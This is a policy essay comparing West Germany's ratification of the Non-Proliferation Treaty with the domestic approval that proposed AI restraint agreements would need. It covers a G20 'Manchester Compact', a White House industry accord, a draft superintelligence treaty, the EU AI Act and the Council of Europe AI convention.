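Bonn had to decide on a treaty that two superpowers had largely written. Allied governments might face the same situation with an agreement to restrain advanced AI. But the proposals of 2025 and 2026 range from promises by companies to a treaty stricter than the NPT, so the domestic approval they would need also varies widely.

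### Three proposals

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree to always keep humans in control of AI systems. Britain presides over the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check the developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

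The urgency comes partly from a warning by the government's own AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham's office did not say whether the compact would be legally binding. G20 leaders normally issue political declarations, which need every member government's agreement but no parliamentary vote. An opposition party could not block such a declaration in a ratification vote, just as the CDU/CSU could not block the Helsinki Final Act that way.

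The White House Accord on Super Intelligence involves no foreign government. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of supervision. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the other three layers. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that the measures might one day become law.

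A binding treaty would demand far more. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and fear that building it would lead to human extinction. Their preamble follows the NPT's.

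The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to inspection. They would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence and deny AI chips to states outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist, and they suggest building up to it in stages.

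| | Manchester Compact, as a G20 declaration | White House accord | Treaty on the lines of the 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the commitment | Governments | Six companies | States |
| German cabinet | Must agree | No role | Must agree |
| Bundestag | No vote needed | No role | Must pass a consent law |
| Bundesrat | No vote needed | No role | Can object, or must consent if the law's content requires it |
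| German constitutional court | Little to review | No role | Can review the consent law |
| EU institutions | The EU must agree as a G20 member | No role | Council and European Parliament, for matters that EU law covers |
| British Parliament | No vote needed | No role | The Commons can block ratification and the Lords cannot, but both consider any implementing law |

The treaty would raise harder constitutional questions in Germany than the NPT did. The Basic Law protects private property and freedom of research, and opponents could invoke these protections against a research ban and the compulsory relocation of chips. Any state government or a quarter of the Bundestag's members could challenge the law approving the treaty in the constitutional court. In 1974, a challenge from the Bundestag required a third of its members.

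Deputies would also be voting on limits that others could change. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately in urgent cases, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it. By contrast, an amendment to the NPT binds only the members that ratify it.

A German coalition might now be harder to win over than Kiesinger's was. In 1968 the government would have had a majority without the CSU's 49 seats. When the CDU, CSU and SPD formed another government in May 2025, they held 328 of the Bundestag's 630 seats, including the CSU's 44. Without the CSU, the government would have been 32 seats short of a majority. The CSU could therefore deny the government a majority of its own by voting against an agreement, without having to threaten the parliamentary group it shares with the CDU.

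Germany could not decide alone whether to join such an agreement. The European Union has exclusive power to conclude an international agreement that may affect its common rules, and its AI Act already regulates large models. Member states remain responsible for national security, so a treaty that covers both security and the EU's common rules might need approval from the EU and from each participating state. West Germany faced a similar problem with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, when its membership in Euratom meant it had to wait for Italy before completing ratification.

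### The AI Act in November 2023

Allied governments had one serious argument about binding rules for powerful models, in the last weeks of negotiation over the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament wanted to impose duties on the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. France, Germany and Italy resisted, arguing in a joint paper of November 2023 that the EU should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, initially without sanctions.

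Industry was the main reason. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which were trying to catch up with American companies, warned that heavy rules would hold them back. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022.

France, Germany and Italy were one state short of a veto. A law of this kind needed the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The three had almost half the population between them, but a blocking minority must include at least four states.

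They used this position to bargain. On the night of 8 December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models, with testing and incident reporting for the most powerful ones. The Act presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The negotiators kept codes of practice as a way for companies to show that they comply. A few days later President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

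The German government also needed agreement among its three coalition parties, the SPD, the Greens and the FDP. When German coalition partners disagree on an EU law, Germany usually abstains, which has the same effect as voting no. Volker Wissing, the FDP's digital minister, withheld his approval of the EU's AI Act until the end of January 2024. On 2 February, the ambassadors of all 27 member states accepted the text.

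Wissing's hesitation resembles the CSU's in 1968, but it lasted weeks rather than fifteen months. One difference was that the Act could have passed without Germany if enough other governments had supported it, whereas in 1968 only Bonn could sign the NPT for West Germany.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the accompanying code of practice, although Mistral's chief executive had just joined other business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act. By then Germany was more concerned with the uses of AI in industry. In November 2025 Germany and France jointly called for a one-year delay to the rules on high-risk uses, but not to the duties on models.

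In 2026 Germany, France and Italy also left a wider agreement on AI, the Council of Europe's convention, to the EU. None of them had signed it in its own name.

### One ratification in two years

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The EU and eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The convention does not limit how powerful a model may be, so it should have been much easier to accept than the NPT.

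Ten parties, including Britain, the United States and the EU, signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the first day, 5 September 2024. Eunews reported that the organisation's secretary general hoped ratifications would follow quickly. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026 and a single ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May 2026.

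The AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. The NPT needed 43 ratifications and entered into force after twenty months, whereas the AI convention still needed four more ratifications after twenty-five months.

The European Parliament cleared the way for the EU to ratify the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the vote as 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions. The headline is slightly misleading, because the EU had already signed the convention in 2024.

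The other signatories seem to have delayed ratification more because it is a low priority than because of organised resistance. This is partly a guess, since the treaty database lists dates and declarations but no reasons. It would fit the West German case, where the longest wait came when no party at home was blocking the treaty. The United States is probably different, since it signed under President Biden and Trump has opposed new AI safety rules.

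Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies directly or deal with those companies by other measures. The EU declared that it would meet its duty on private companies by applying its existing AI Act, so ratifying required little of it. Norway promised to apply the obligations to companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government, by contrast, wants common international standards before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. One ratification is weak evidence, but it suggests that a government finds a treaty easier to ratify when its own law already meets most of the treaty's requirements. Britain is also seeking a new agreement although it has not yet ratified the one it signed on the first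 day.

### Two classes of states

Current worries about dependence on American AI resemble the complaint that the NPT divided states into two classes. Liz Kendall, as British technology secretary, said that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier (Kendall, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). Her department's summary, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (DSIT), describes a choice between a Britain that shapes its own AI future and "one left at its mercy".

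Manthorpe reports in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that the Trump administration's decision to cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model, caused a "major panic" among thinkers on AI outside the United States, who were urging their governments to act. Anyone who fears dependence on Washington would have reason to object to a treaty that made it permanent, though these thinkers were not objecting to a treaty.

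The 2025 draft would be open to that charge. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and each could veto decisions. Scher and colleagues say that the council emulates the "NPT's Board of Governors". That board belongs to the IAEA, and none of its 35 members has a veto. West Germany could sit on it and vote. Under the draft, an ally outside the council could at most attend some of its discussions, if the council invited it.

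Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can respond quickly and could later admit other states with significant power over AI development. They can also point out that the limits on training would apply to the United States and China themselves. In this respect the draft is fairer than the NPT, which put no such limit on the nuclear powers.

The agreement would be only partly fair, because companies could keep using models they had trained before it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit in mid-2025. Countries whose companies had no such models by then could not train their own once the agreement took effect. The date of entry into force would then divide countries rather as the NPT's cut-off date of 1 January 1967 did.

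### The cost to industry

France, Germany and Italy have already used the industrial argument against AI rules much milder than a ban. The argument was weak against the NPT but would be much stronger against the 2025 draft, which would stop companies from improving their main product. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the draft's proposed limit.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They note that people could go on using existing AI, and that the treaty's technical body could exempt areas such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. They consider any remaining loss worth bearing if the alternative is even a 10 per cent chance of extinction. A parliament that did not share this estimate would have little reason to accept the loss. In Bonn, by contrast, even critics of the Non-Proliferation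 Treaty such as Stoltenberg and Guttenberg supported its aim of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

### What "control" and "superintelligence" mean

Bonn spent years on the meaning of "control" in the NPT, and Burnham has put the same word at the centre of his proposal. His office explains it as the ability to notice when AI is going wrong and to step in. If AI systems designed most of a new model and an engineer approved only the result, one government might call that human control and another might not. Burnham warns about AI development that involves "little or no human at all", so the governments would be disagreeing about the case that worries him.

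"Superintelligence" already has incompatible meanings. On the day of the White House accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The draft treaty defines it as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A parliament could not realistically wait for proof that a system met that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

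This makes the numbers more important than the words, and a number is easier to write into a law. But a fixed limit weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 27 × 10²⁴ today, and the limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² to hold ability constant. The draft's research ban is meant to stop this progress, and the power to change thresholds quickly is a backup in case the ban fails. A treaty that is more precise when parliament approves it will need more frequent revision afterwards.

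### Inspectors and trade secrets

West German companies had feared industrial espionage under the NPT. The Verification Agreement largely settled the matter, because it let inspectors track nuclear material without learning everything about how a plant worked.

AI has no comparable material for inspectors to weigh. Under the 2025 draft, a company planning a training run above 10²² operations would have to submit all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would be on site, and either could refuse approval. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, so a French company would have to reveal its methods to the governments of its two strongest competitors. That is a far more serious intrusion than the one German industry complained about in 1967.

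Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan. Their safeguards include logged and supervised access, a ban on removing data from the site, and a limit of twenty surprise inspections a year in any one country. They also hope for tamper-resistant devices on the chips, which would reduce the number of visits. Gerhard Stoltenberg had similar hopes for the Karlsruhe instruments for tracking nuclear material. European governments would probably ask for an inspectorate of their own between their companies and the superpowers, as they had with Euratom.

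### Agreement over the allies' heads

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to lead and nearly all other states to follow. They would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose economic sanctions if that failed. They defend the plan as realistic because the two countries lead in AI and no limit would work without them. Kiesinger's phrase about complicity between the superpowers would describe this plan fairly well.

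Burnham's approach is less open to the complaint. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that he presents Britain as an honest broker. Germany, France, Italy, Japan, Canada and South Korea are all G20 members and would help to write the text. But every other member, including the United States, China and Russia, could hold it up.

Some smaller allies would have more bargaining power than most states had over the NPT. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that make the most advanced chips, so controls on chip production would depend heavily on the Netherlands, which is not a G20 member. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, whose status Beijing disputes. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound without joining, as it does with the NPT. The dispute over West Berlin kept Bonn from depositing its ratification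 in Moscow, and Taiwan's status could cause similar problems for an agreement on chips, to which Taiwan would matter far more than Berlin did to the NPT.

### What West Germany did not have to give up

The NPT required West Germany to give up an option it was not using. No allied state has made a promise about AI comparable to West Germany's 1954 renunciation of nuclear weapons production, and the 2025 draft would stop the work of companies in several allied states.

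Far more money is also at stake with AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites reports that Anthropic's draft share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors, pension funds and employees with a stake in such companies could press a parliament to reject limits on AI.

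AI companies take part in the politics directly. In 1967 a minister had to ask the nuclear industry's association to criticise the NPT. In 2026 six companies signed the White House accord themselves, and Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before he addressed the committee. Governments also depend on the companies for much of what they know about AI. In January 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and worked closely with the laboratories, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). Companies that oppose a treaty can withhold cooperation or move their work elsewhere, and the Thyssen steel group could not easily have done either in response to the NPT.

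Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear precedent shows that a mechanism is feasible, not that it will work. The NPT did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons, and they believe that a single failure with superintelligence could be fatal. A treaty that tolerates a few holdouts, as the NPT did for years with West Germany among them, would not meet their standard. A parliament's delay would therefore be more dangerous than it was with the NPT, and other governments would have more reason to punish it.

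### Parliaments that want more restraint

In Bonn the resistance came from parties that thought the government was conceding too much, but in Britain some of the pressure has come from people who want the government to do more. In the Lords debate of January 2026, a peer who had prepared the speech with the organisation ControlAI called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Westminster Brief's *AI systems risks*). The minister offered testing and up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable, but not a treaty.

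Leaders can also change course quickly. Shortly before Burnham became prime minister, Manthorpe found that Burnham and his team did not treat AI as a priority in itself. By the end of November, Burnham had promised to put it at the top of the G20's agenda.

Public opinion seems favourable, but the evidence is limited. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, cites British polls with support for AI regulation as high as 89 per cent and thinks a bill could attract both Reform UK and Green voters. Ritchie is arguing for such a bill and quotes the top of the range. People who support regulation in general may also not support a treaty that limits British companies. In the Allensbach poll of March 1967, most of the West Germans who favoured signing the NPT did so only if industry suffered no harm. A pollster who asked about AI limits in the same way might find that support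 is similarly conditional.

A voluntary accord avoids all these obstacles. Trump could announce his within a day because no legislature had to approve it. Its signatories and supporters disagree about how much it achieves. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that stopped complying would break no law, and a later president could ignore it.

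West Germany's slow ratification of the NPT made its commitment harder to abandon. When the CDU/CSU returned to government in 1982, Manfred Wörner became defence minister and Alois Mertes became a minister of state in the foreign ministry. Both had voted against the NPT in 1974, but West Germany stayed in the treaty.
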